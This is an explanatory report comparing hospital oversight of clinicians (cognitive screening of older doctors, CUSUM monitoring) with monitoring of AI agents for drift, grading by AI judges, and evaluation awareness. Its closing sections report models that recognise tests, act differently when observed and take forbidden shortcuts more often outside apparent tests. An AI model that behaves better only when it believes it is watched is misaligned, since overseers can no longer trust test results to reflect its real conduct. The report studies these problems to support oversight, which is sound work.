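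Comparison with peers also hides a decline that starts from a high level. Suppose the best surgeon in a department has a complication rate of 3% and the department's average is 5%. Over ten years the surgeon's rate rises to 5%. The risk to this surgeon's patients has risen by two-thirds, but the scorecard shows an average performer. To see the change, the hospital would need to compare the surgeon's current results with earlier ones.

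Even then, the yearly change is small compared with random variation. If the complication rate of a surgeon who does 150 operations a year rises from 5% to 10% over ten years, the expected number of complications starts at 7.5 and rises by less than one each year. Chance alone typically moves the count up or down by two or three. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 colonoscopies each in the first period and 34 in the second. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a six-point fall in a single doctor, researchers would need about 820 of that doctor's colonoscopies from each period.

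Hospitals keep their thresholds high because a single period's score is too unreliable to justify the extra reviews that lower thresholds would trigger. Suppose a hospital investigates any surgeon with at least twice the average number of complications, or 15 in 150 operations. A surgeon whose true complication rate has risen to 8% would reach that number in only about one year in five. The hospital restarts the count each year, so it never considers four years of mediocre results together. Doctors whose skills are fading often also take fewer cases, which leaves the hospital with less data when it needs more.

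### Testing every clinician over 70

Some hospitals test older clinicians without waiting for their clinical results to worsen. Since 2016, Yale New Haven Hospital in Connecticut has required all clinicians aged 70 or over to have an eye examination and a test of mental functioning when they apply for privileges or seek to renew them. For the test of mental functioning, a neuropsychologist gives 16 short tests, which take 50 to 90 minutes in all. *How Yale's Flagship Hospital Determines Aging Clinicians' Fitness to Practice* (Cheney, 2020) lists the abilities tested, which include memory, verbal fluency, processing speed under pressure, visual reasoning, and the ability to adapt behavior to changing circumstances.

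The tests have no single pass mark. If a healthy person had a 5% chance of a low score on each of 16 unrelated tests, more than half of healthy people would get at least one low score. The real tests overlap, so the share is smaller, but someone still has to judge the whole pattern of scores. At Yale, a committee of the current and previous chief medical officers, a geriatrician and the neuropsychologist who gave the tests does this. Clinicians with normal scores go through ordinary renewal and repeat the tests in two years. Those with scores slightly below normal can also continue, but they repeat the tests in one year. More serious weaknesses lead to a full neuropsychological examination or an evaluation of the person's ability to practice.

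By January 2019 the hospital had tested 141 clinicians, whose average age was 74. The oldest was 92. According to Cheney, 81 scored within normal limits and 34 scored marginally below. *Cognitive testing of older clinicians prior to recredentialing* (Cooney and Balcezak, 2020) reported that 18, or 12.7%, had deficits that could impair their ability to practice. The Hospitalist reports that six of the 18 retired and the other 12 agreed to work only in closely proctored settings.

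Nobody had raised concerns about any of the 18 clinicians with the hospital's authorities before the tests, according to Leo Cooney, a Yale geriatrician, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Yale study sheds light on cognitive abilities of physicians over 70*. This is the most direct evidence that existing reviews miss cognitive decline, since all 18 held or were seeking privileges at the hospital. But it doesn't show whether the reviews failed to detect worsening care or the care had not yet worsened. The hospital did not test younger clinicians for comparison, and a low score on a memory test doesn't show that a clinician has made mistakes with patients.

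Other programs report quite different consequences, according to KFF Health News. Hartford HealthCare, also in Connecticut, found some degree of impairment in 14.4% of the 160 people it screened in its first two years. The University of Virginia's health system has screened about 200 since 2011, and the results significantly changed a doctor's practice or privileges in only four cases. The two Connecticut hospitals counted test results, while Virginia counted decisions, which must depend heavily on how much impairment a program's committee will accept. The doctors in Virginia are therefore unlikely to be as much healthier as the figures suggest.

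Screening is cheap by hospital standards. Hartford's program cost $50,000 to $60,000 a year. Over two years, that came to roughly $700 for each person screened, about the cost of processing one reappointment. Most national medical organizations instead recommend that doctors volunteer for testing and report colleagues who seem impaired. Thomas Gallagher, an internist and bioethicist at the University of Washington, told KFF Health News that neither works well, because doctors hesitate to report one another and people in cognitive decline are often the last to notice it.

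### The lawsuit against Yale New Haven

In February 2020 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, sued the hospital. The EEOC (2020) argues that the policy violates the Age Discrimination in Employment Act because it applies only to people aged 70 and over. The agency also relies on the Americans with Disabilities Act, which bars employers from requiring employees to have medical examinations unless the examinations are job-related and consistent with business necessity.

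The hospital has struggled to prove that the tests help patients. Bloomberg Law's *Yale Lacks Proof Testing Older Doctors Aided Safety, EEOC Says* (2022) reports the agency's claim that the hospital admitted in testimony that it had no such proof. The agency thought this admission should decide the disability claim, but in April 2022 the court refused to let it seek an early ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Loses Bid for Quick Win on Yale’s Testing of Older Doctors* (2022). Any hospital would find the benefit hard to prove, because if a program removes 18 clinicians before anything goes wrong, nobody can identify the patients they would have harmed.

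In October 2026 the federal district court in Connecticut cleared the case for trial (Colvin, 2026, *Yale New Haven Hospital can't ditch lawsuit over age-biased physician test*). Both sides had asked for judgment without a trial, and the court denied both requests (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026, *EEOC Lawsuit Against Yale for Age Discrimination Will Proceed*). The two sides agree that age is the single greatest indicator of cognitive decline and that the decline can be difficult to detect, but they disagree about whether the examinations are vital to patients' safety and whether they are broader than necessary. The court held that it needed to hear evidence on the policy's purpose, workings and effects before it could decide whether the age of 70 is a legitimate stand-in for fitness to practice.

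The hospital argues, among other things, that assessing older clinicians individually would be "impossible or highly impractical". This is an awkward argument for any accredited hospital, because the Joint Commission requires it to assess every clinician individually. If OPPE could reliably detect a slow decline, a hospital would have little need for an age threshold. The argument is more convincing as a description of OPPE's limits in practice.

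Yale's program has continued, but the suit has led Hartford HealthCare, Driscoll Children's Hospital in Texas and other hospitals to pause or end theirs, and few new ones have started. A hospital could avoid the charge of age discrimination by testing everyone, but it would then spend most of its testing budget on people in their forties, very few of whom would fail.

### A score that updates after every case

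Hospitals can also learn more from the results they already collect by plotting them on a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. The chart tracks a running score that rises with failures, falls with successes and triggers an alarm at a set threshold. Because the score carries over from one case to the next, a long run of slightly poor results can add up to an alarm.

To set up the chart, a hospital chooses an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one. Suppose these are 5% and 10%, and that a failure is any serious complication. A complication is twice as likely if the surgeon's true rate is 10% as it is if the rate is 5%. An operation without one is slightly less likely, at 90% instead of 95%, a ratio of 0.947. Multiplying these ratios case by case would measure how strongly the record favors the worse rate. It is simpler to add their natural logarithms:

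- after a failure, add ln(0.10/0.05) = ln 2 = 0.693
- after a success, add ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054, which means subtracting 0.054
- if the result is below zero, set the score to zero

About 13 successes cancel one failure. Suppose the imaginary surgeon starts at zero and completes ten operations without a complication, so the score stays at zero. The eleventh patient has a complication, and the score rises to 0.693. Five good results bring it down to 0.42, and a second complication raises it to 1.12. If the next 21 operations go well, it returns to zero.

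Without the floor at zero, a good surgeon's score would fall so far that it could hide a later decline. After 1,000 operations at a 5% rate, the score would average about −17. If the surgeon's rate then doubled, the score would take about 800 more operations to climb back to zero. With the floor, the score has no such deficit to make up, even after twenty good years, so the chart is well suited to detecting skills that fade late in a career.

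The hospital must also choose a threshold. If it chooses 2.94, the natural logarithm of 19, an alarm means the results since the score last left zero are at least 19 times as likely under the 10% rate as under the 5% rate. Starting from zero, five complications within 14 operations would trigger an alarm, as would six within 28 or ten within 83. A hospital that wanted fewer false alarms could set the threshold at 10, which requires a ratio of about 22,000.

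### Detection time and false alarms

Two standard approximations show what a threshold, h, does. At a 10% failure rate the score rises by an average of 0.02065 per case, and at 5% it would fall by an average of 0.01671 if there were no floor. The average waits are then:

cases until the chart detects a 10% rate ≈ (h − 1 + e^−h) / 0.02065

cases between false alarms at a 5% rate ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / 0.01671

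Both formulas leave out overshoot, the amount by which the last failure carries the score past the threshold, so the true waits are somewhat longer. The wait for detection grows roughly linearly with the threshold h, while the wait for a false alarm grows exponentially. Raising h from 2.94 to 10 makes detection about four and a half times slower but false alarms nearly 1,500 times rarer. The table applies the formulas to a surgeon who performs 150 operations a year and to an automated system with 10,000 graded cases a day, arriving evenly around the clock.

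| | Threshold 2.94 | Threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases to detect a 10% rate | about 97 | about 436 |
| Cases between false alarms | about 900 | about 1.3 million |
| Surgeon: time to detect | 8 months | 2 years 11 months |
| Surgeon: time between false alarms | 6 years | 8,800 years |
| System: time to detect | 14 minutes | 63 minutes |
| System: time between false alarms | 2 hours | 4 months |

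A hospital would have to choose something like the lower threshold, because with the higher one an entire renewal term could pass before an alarm. The lower threshold would give a department of 20 surgeons with acceptable rates about three false alarms a year, and more if the hospital ran several monitoring charts on each surgeon. That is manageable if an alarm leads only to a colleague reading some patient records.

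At the same lower threshold, the automated system would give about 11 false alarms a day, and its operators would soon ignore them. The higher threshold suits the system much better, since the chart would still detect the problem in only about an hour. With so many cases, the operators could also look for much smaller changes. A chart designed to distinguish a 6% failure rate from 5%, with the threshold still at 10, would detect the change in less than a day and give a false alarm about every six years. The surgeon's hospital would need 60 years of operations to detect the same change. All of this depends on somebody grading the 10,000 cases correctly, which may be much harder than drawing the chart.

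For the surgeon, the chart is a modest improvement over ordinary review. An earlier example used a rule that opened a focused review after five or more complications in 50 cases. If the hospital applied this rule to consecutive batches of 50, it would detect a 10% complication rate after about 88 cases on average, slightly sooner than the chart, but would raise a false alarm about every 480 cases. The chart with the lower threshold raises about half as many false alarms, and how quickly it detects a decline doesn't depend on whether the surgeon's results worsen at the beginning or in the middle of a batch.

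A gradual decline is harder to detect than a sudden one, even with a CUSUM. With these settings, the score tends to rise only when the true failure rate is above about 7.2%. If a surgeon's rate climbs from 5% by one percentage point a year, the score won't start trending upward for more than two years, and an alarm may take much longer. A hospital could set the unacceptable rate closer to the acceptable one, but it would then need many more cases to tell them apart.

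The chart also has to allow for how sick the patients are. Hospitals can do this by predicting each patient's risk of failure and using it to score the evidence that the surgeon's odds of failure (the chance of failure divided by the chance of success) have doubled. For a patient with a 2% risk, a failure adds 0.67 to the score and a success subtracts 0.02. For a patient with a 30% risk, a failure adds only 0.43 and a success subtracts 0.26. Surgeons who operate on very sick patients are therefore penalized less for a death and credited more for a survival, provided that the predicted risks are right.

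In 2003, David Spiegelhalter and colleagues tested a similar chart on records from two English scandals. Too many children having heart surgery in Bristol died in the 1980s and 1990s, and Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered patients over more than two decades. In both cases the running score would have crossed its threshold while the doctors were still practicing. But the researchers already knew which doctors to look at. A health service that ran the same chart on every family doctor would also have had to investigate many innocent ones, such as those who look after nursing homes.

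## How does an AI agent's competence change, and who can grade its work?

A minimum caseload helps protect patients because a surgeon who doesn't operate for a year may lose skill. It would do nothing to maintain an AI model's skill. A model's abilities depend on its weights, the numbers that training produced, and these stay the same until somebody changes them, even if nobody uses the model for a year.

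An agent's results can change after a hospital approves it, because they depend on more than its model. Developers replace models, edit instructions and connect new tools. The agent's memory fills up, and the patients and records it deals with change. Engineers call the resulting change in performance "drift."

### Where drift comes from

The most obvious cause of a change in an agent's competence is a new model. Canvas Medical, which makes health-record software, has an agent called Hyperscribe that listens to a patient's visit and turns the conversation into chart entries. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested seven versions of it on 823 cases. The first four versions, which differed mainly in their instructions and data formats, had median scores of 83% to 84%. The fifth used newer models, and the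 median rose to 95%. A jump this large after four flat results is unlikely to be due to chance, though several of the researchers work for Canvas.

A model's behavior can also change without any announcement. In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had become worse. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the company traced the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the models. One, a routing error, affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour. Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that a bug in Sonnet 4 lasted a month, from August 5 to September 4.

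Such changes seem to be fairly common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) checked 189 online model services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes across 29 of them.

Instructions are easier to change than models, and a small edit can do damage. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to the instructions of Claude Code, its programming agent, to shorten its answers. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company withdrew the line after four days. People may also edit instructions without permission. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which users of the chatbot Grok received a version with altered instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees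 for two and a bad update for the third.

Hyperscribe's developers also replaced one of its tools, the speech-to-text service, after clinicians complained that Hyperscribe mixed up speakers. In one case, it recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. These complaints fell sharply after the change, but the developers had rewritten the relevant instructions at the same time, so nobody can say how much the new service contributed.

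Memory can make an agent worse even when everything in it is relevant. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) tested eight models on the records of 2,000 patients. The models made predictions at several points in each patient's history, either afresh or with their earlier assessments carried forward. Carrying the assessments forward increased the average error in all eight models, by between 0.4 and 3.6 percentage points. Losing memory can also make an agent worse. In March 2026, a bug in Claude Code began deleting the agent's earlier reasoning at every turn, which made it forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug two weeks later.

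Finally, an agent's competence can change because its surroundings change, even if the agent stays the same. The clearest evidence comes from a much simpler system, a fixed formula that the Veterans Health Administration uses to predict which patients will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, 2025) applied the formula to more than five million veterans a year. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores in 2016, 2017 and 2018, between 18% and 19% went on to be hospitalized or die. The share fell to 15.7% for 2019 and 14.3% for 2020.

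The formula flagged about 48% of the patients who were later hospitalized or died, both at the start of the period and at the end. But fewer patients had either outcome, so a larger share of the warnings were false. Kolla and colleagues link the change to the COVID-19 pandemic, which had also led to a surge of alerts from a widely used sepsis algorithm. The pandemic can't be the whole explanation, because the larger drop came with the scores from December 2019, whose 90-day follow-up was over by the end of March 2020.

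### A step that reaches every copy

Many of these changes are sudden. Hyperscribe's scores were flat and then jumped, and the results of the veterans' formula held steady for three years and then dropped. An aging surgeon's complication rate might rise by half a percentage point a year, but an agent can change substantially from one day to the next.

A change in one surgeon also affects only that surgeon's patients. A hospital may run hundreds of copies of an agent with the same model and instructions, and an update can change all of them within minutes. A scorecard that compared the copies with one another would not show the change, just as it would not have shown the shared fall in detection rates at the Polish colonoscopy centers. With software, though, the hospital can update some copies first and compare them with the rest.

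In some ways a sudden change is easier to deal with than a slow decline. If the hospital knows when it happened, it can compare the cases before and after. It may also be able to restore the earlier version, as Anthropic did with its instructions, which isn't possible with a surgeon whose skills have declined.

However, several steps together can look like ordinary variation. Claude Code's problems in spring 2026 came from three changes made on different dates and affecting different groups of users. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but the complaints were hard to distinguish from normal feedback, and its internal tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Memory is also an exception to the pattern, because copies that store different experiences can drift gradually and in different directions, much as surgeons do.

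### When is it still the agent the hospital approved?

An update may change everything about an approved AI agent except its name, whereas a surgeon who takes a training course is still the same person, with the same license and record. The hospital needs some way to decide whether the agent's track record from before the update still applies.

By the strictest definition, two systems are the same only if they would give the same range of responses to every possible request. Chauvin and colleagues use this definition and test for changes by repeatedly sending a model the single letter "x" and recording the probabilities it assigns to the first piece of text in its reply. If the averages shift by more than chance would explain, something has changed. Checking a service every hour costs about 14 cents a year, but only 23% of the services on one large marketplace reveal these probabilities.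 *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. It uses prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to give either of two replies, so even a tiny change in the model changes which reply is more likely.

These tests are useful as alarms, but the definition behind them is too strict for approvals. New hardware could set off the alarm without affecting any patients, and a hospital that withdrew its approval each time would rarely have an approved agent.

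*RADE* (2026), a framework for managing AI systems, suggests measuring how often an update changes the system's decisions. The hospital keeps a fixed set of requests, runs the old and new versions on all of them, and calculates the share with different outcomes. For example, a scheduling agent might be able to move an appointment, leave it alone or refer the request to a clerk. If the two versions differ on 30 of 2,000 requests, the share is 1.5%, and a person can read all 30. Perhaps 28 are harmless, but in the other two the new version moves an urgent follow-up that the old one referred to the clerk.

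Comparing accuracy alone could miss this, because two versions that each get 95% of requests right may fail on entirely different requests, in which case up to 10% of the outcomes would differ. *RADE* acknowledges that the measure can also miss changes. If both versions move an appointment but the new one moves it to the wrong day, the type of outcome is the same and the measure records no change. The hospital must therefore also check whether the answers are correct.

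The evidence is against basing review on the size of an update, with a full review for a new model and none for a small edit. One added line measurably hurt Claude Code, while several rounds of changes to Hyperscribe's instructions and data formats barely changed its median score. It is safer to run the stored requests after every known change and use the results to decide how much further review the agent needs. If an update lets the agent do something new, such as ordering tests, its record at scheduling is no evidence that it will do the new work well.

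This depends on the hospital knowing about the change. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) recommends that hospitals require vendors to flag version changes that could affect safety, and notes that a changed tool may need another review. That would cover deliberate updates but would not have covered the bugs of August 2025, which Anthropic itself took weeks to identify, so a hospital would also need to run its own tests on a schedule.

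### Why 10,000 cases may be worth only 480

Surgeons are hard to assess because they have too few cases. An agent can do thousands of jobs a day, but that only partly solves the problem, because its mistakes tend to repeat. If the scheduling agent mishandles a request from a patient who needs an interpreter, it will probably mishandle the next such request too, and the hospital will learn little from the second failure.

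Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

m is the number of cases of each type, and ρ is the correlation between the results of cases of the same type. ρ is 0 if the result of one case doesn't help predict the others, and 1 if all cases of a type succeed or fail together. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent cases that would be equally informative.

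Suppose the hospital grades 10,000 jobs, 100 of each of 100 types, and the correlation within a type is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2, or 20.8, so the effective sample size is about 480. If the agent failed at 5% of the jobs, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for 10,000 independent jobs.

Grading more jobs of the same types hardly helps. Another 10,000 would raise the effective sample size from 480 to 490, and no number could raise it above 500. If the hospital instead graded ten jobs of each of 1,000 types, those 10,000 jobs would be equivalent to about 3,570 independent cases.

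The calculation treats the 100 types as a sample of the wider range of work the agent will meet, because a hospital can seldom be sure what its patients will ask for next year. If the agent only ever handled those 100 types, 10,000 cases would measure its performance on them very well. Surgeons' cases are also correlated, since a surgeon with a bad habit repeats it, but 20 copies of an agent all share the same habits, unlike 20 surgeons in a department. The earlier CUSUM example, with its automated system handling 10,000 cases a day, assumed independent cases, so it overstates the time between false alarms for an agent whose failures cluster.

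### Outcomes and clinicians as graders

The hospital also needs a way to decide which cases are failures. For some tasks, software can check the result, such as whether an appointment is on the right day or a dose calculation is correct. For work that needs interpretation, the hospital has to rely on what later happens to the patient, on clinicians' opinions, or on another AI model.

Published research will seldom show a hospital in advance how an agent will perform in daily use. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies of medical agents and found that they relied mostly on public benchmarks, simulations, old records and small expert panels. The hospital's own grading may therefore be the first real evidence.

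Later outcomes are the most objective standard. The veterans' formula could be wrong about who would die, but afterward no one disputed who had. But outcomes come late. Anthropic made its three troublesome changes to Claude Code within about six weeks. If a medical agent had changed on the same schedule, the first 90-day outcomes would have arrived after all three changes, when the version responsible might no longer exist. Some outcomes are also never recorded. Okunola, in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, points out that hospitals may lack the data to monitor models directly, while indirect methods, such as watching for shifts in a model's inputs, can miss drift that matters to patients.

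A good outcome can also follow bad work. An agent that writes up a visit might leave out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns, and most patients would be fine anyway. A clinician who compared the note with the conversation could catch the omission.

However, clinicians disagree with one another. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared AI tools' answers to questions that doctors had asked in practice. Physicians who rated the same pair of answers agreed 74% to 77% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the five aspects they rated and only 0.09 on the fifth, how easily a reader could verify the answer. The values for the first four are close to the 0.28 found among physicians who reviewed adverse events in hospitals,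 so grading an AI system seems to be about as subjective as grading a colleague.

Lack of time is the greater obstacle. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reports that one vendor's system drafts notes for more than a million visits a week. Checking each note for ten minutes would take more than 4,000 full-time clinicians.

### When an AI judge replaces the experts

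An AI judge is a model that grades another system's work against written criteria. The review *Artificial Authority* describes a study by Croxford and colleagues in which a judge took 22 seconds to assess a summary of a patient's records, compared with about ten minutes for a physician. The judge's scores also agreed well with the physicians' (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Canvas Medical had twenty clinicians spend 919 hours on the scoring checklists for Hyperscribe's 823 test cases, then used software to apply the checklists to about 57,000 notes. Shah and colleagues put the cost of a checklist at $29.50 when a clinician wrote it and two cents when a model did.

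The paper by Abou Mrad and colleagues, published in November 2026, is more cautious about AI judges. It cites a finding that replacing an expert panel with one AI judge changed the preferred text in 41.7% of comparisons. The figure comes from *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026), which tested six judges on documents from a German university hospital. For this comparison, a single judge chose between human-written and AI-written discharge summaries. The experts preferred the human-written summary 84.6% of the time and the AI-written one 7.4% of the time, and called the rest ties. The judge chose the AI-written summary 33.7% of the time and recorded no ties.

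The audit also found that the same judge gave a different rating from the experts in 57.2% of cases when it scored texts one at a time. Another judge, which checked letters to patients for errors, missed 10% of those that experts considered major or critical, and its miss rate was that low only because it also raised many false alarms. When the researchers swapped the order of two summaries, the judges reversed between 17% and 34% of their choices. Giving the judges detailed definitions of the criteria made their ratings less accurate.

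The 41.7% is not a general error rate for AI judges. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 26.9% to 58.4%. All the documents were in German and came from one hospital. The judges were 2025 models that a hospital can run on its own computers, and they are far behind the best models of late 2026.

Stronger models have some of the same problems, though. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same comparisons as the physicians. The three models generally agreed with the physicians about which tool was best but not about how to rank the others. The physicians ranked GPT-5.5's answers last, while GPT-5.5 markedly favored its own. Its rankings correlated slightly negatively with the physicians' (−0.20), and the correlations for the other two models were only 0.47 and 0.27. These correlations are rough because there were only four tools to rank.

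AI judges seem to be worst at noticing what is missing. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test in which eight judge designs did only slightly better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. A high rate of agreement with clinicians can hide this weakness. If five notes in 100 are unsafe, a judge that passes all 100 agrees with the clinicians 95% of the time. A judge that catches all five but raises five false alarms has the same agreement rate, though a hospital would much rather use that judge.

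### Why more judges may not help

A hospital that doubts one reviewer can ask another, and it could do the same with AI judges. A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judges on seven sets of material with graded scores, and on all seven the judges agreed with one another more than with the reference answers. In Feng's study, a panel combining the models had a correlation of −0.07 with the physicians' rankings, worse than two of the three models alone.

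The design effect applies to judges as well as cases. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a study titled "Nine judges, two effective votes". By the formula above, nine judges would be worth two independent ones if their errors had a correlation of about 0.44.

A judge that makes the same mistakes as the agent it grades is even more dangerous, because it may pass the work that most needs correcting. Using a judge from another company helps somewhat. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from four model families all favored answers from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. But in Pakull's audit all the judges favored AI-written text, and some favored it more than the model that had written it did. They may have been responding to a style that many models share, in which case switching suppliers would not remove the bias.

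### Checking the judge

AI judges can drift too. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment with a dated version of GPT-4o as the evaluator. Eight runs in May 2026 showed a strong effect, but eight more in June, with the same procedure and version name, each showed an effect of exactly zero. The paper concludes that a silent update to the model is the only plausible explanation. A fault in the researchers' own software might also explain the zeros, but either way the scores would have misled anyone relying on them.

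Even a known change to an AI judge can make old and new scores impossible to compare. In one audit that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, rewording the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. They recommend freezing the judge's entire setup before testing it, and treating the judge as new after any update to its underlying model.

If an agent's scores suddenly fall, the hospital has to work out whether the agent or the judge has changed. It can rerun the judge on a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already graded. If the judge's scores on those cases have moved, the judge has changed. The fixed set can't show how well the judge grades cases involving new kinds of patients, so clinicians must also grade some recent cases without seeing the judge's scores. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest plotting the disagreements between clinicians and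 the judge on a CUSUM chart.

They are mainly concerned about developers who use a judge's scores to choose between versions of a system. A version whose faults the judge misses will tend to win, so the scores start to influence the care they were supposed to measure. They want independent assessors to compare the winning version with the one it would replace, on cases not used in its development.

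The clinicians' sample must include work that the judge passed, because the judge doesn't refer mistakes it misses. Suppose the judge passes 10,000 of an agent's jobs in a day, and clinicians check 300 of them at random and find no serious errors. The checks take 50 hours at ten minutes each. The clinicians can then be 95% confident that serious errors occur in fewer than about 1% of the passed jobs, but that could still mean almost 100 serious errors that day.

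## Can a doctor or an AI agent distort the review?

Surgeons may work differently when they are being watched, so a proctor who observes ten hernia repairs may not learn how the surgeon usually operates, which is what the hospital wants to know. Scoring may also change how doctors work, if they start to avoid patients who are likely to do badly or find ways to raise their scores that don't help patients. AI agents can cause versions of all these problems, even though they have no careers to protect.

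### Hospitals under inspection

The Joint Commission inspects each hospital without warning every 18 to 36 months. Because the hospital doesn't choose the week, patients who arrive during an inspection should resemble those who arrive shortly before or after it. Michael Barnett, Anupam Jena and colleagues used this similarity to test whether care changes during inspections. They studied Medicare patients at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012, as Miller describes in *Under Scrutiny*, an article from Harvard Medical School.

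Within 30 days, 7.03% of the roughly 245,000 patients admitted during inspections had died, compared with 7.21% of the roughly 1.46 million admitted in the three weeks before or after. After adjustment for patient differences, mortality was 0.12 percentage points lower during inspections (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. At major teaching hospitals it was 0.38 points lower, or about one fewer death per 260 admissions. The researchers also shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, and only about five shuffles produced a change as large as the real one.

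Nobody knows what the staff did differently. Infection rates and the study's other safety measures didn't change significantly, even though inspectors look closely at infection control. AcademyHealth, a health research organization, notes that the study was observational and covered only Medicare patients. The study also compared whole hospitals, so it can't show how much one surgeon improves while a proctor watches. The Joint Commission responded by urging hospitals to treat every week like survey week, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient mortality drops during inspections*, but that advice is harder to follow without knowing which behavior to repeat.

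Observation has a much larger effect on hand washing. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* describes an intensive care unit in São Paulo where human observers saw staff clean their hands 56% of the times they should have in one phase and 65% in another. With no observer present, sensors recorded 40%. The sensors had roughly agreed with the observers when both were counting, so most of the gap probably comes from staff behaving differently when watched, though the 40% also includes nights. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* cites earlier studies that found gaps of 7 to 34 percentage points between open and secret observation.

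A surgeon can wash their hands more often when a proctor is watching, but can't suddenly acquire better technique. The imaginary surgeon who lost the robotic privilege pulled too hard on the bowel even with the proctor watching. Proctored cases probably show something close to a surgeon's best work, so a fault in them is strong evidence of a problem. Ten clean cases are weaker evidence that a surgeon usually operates safely, because one who normally rushes or skips checks can avoid doing so for ten operations.

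### AI models that recognize a test

An AI model can often recognize a test from the text it receives. The scenario may be too tidy, or the person asking may seem to know the answer already. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured evaluation awareness, the ability to tell tests from real use, in 12 models. They asked each model which of 746 transcripts came from tests (413) and which from real use (333). A model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three US companies scored higher than that company's older ones. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese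 models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near the American level within months.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their scores measure whether a model can recognize a test when prompted, not how often it considers the question on its own. Reviewers also can't rely on a model to mention that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found internal signals that distinguished tests from real use in all six models they examined, but at least 94% of each model's answers contained no hint of this distinction. The signals barely predicted which answers would mention a test. They also report that an outside evaluator declined to judge one leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

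It matters more to a reviewer whether an agent behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic looked for this in its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, using tools that read the model's internal state. In 43% of transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

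Some experiments suggest that tests make models look safer than they are. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in a setting that tempted it to do so. When the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a 2025 talk, describes a related experiment on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

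OpenAI's results point the other way. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond when they meet a warning, restriction or obstacle partway through a long task. All six models did worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose had a large effect, which reversed when the stated purpose was wrong. This may help explain peralice's result, because the added line said that the benchmark measured behavior.

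Other work also suggests that a test's supposed purpose matters. According to *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, one model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated them as a test of its limits. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes an experiment that adjusted models' internal sense of being tested. Reducing that sense in the model Qwen3 raised the share of harmful tasks it carried out in realistic scenarios from 20% to 42%. In another model, QwQ, *increasing* it raised the share from 36% to 56%, perhaps because the model treated simulated actions as harmless.

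A hospital therefore can't correct an agent's test results by subtracting a standard amount to account for better behavior during testing. The results may be too high or too low, and the error can change when the model changes.

### Surgeons who turn away the sickest patients

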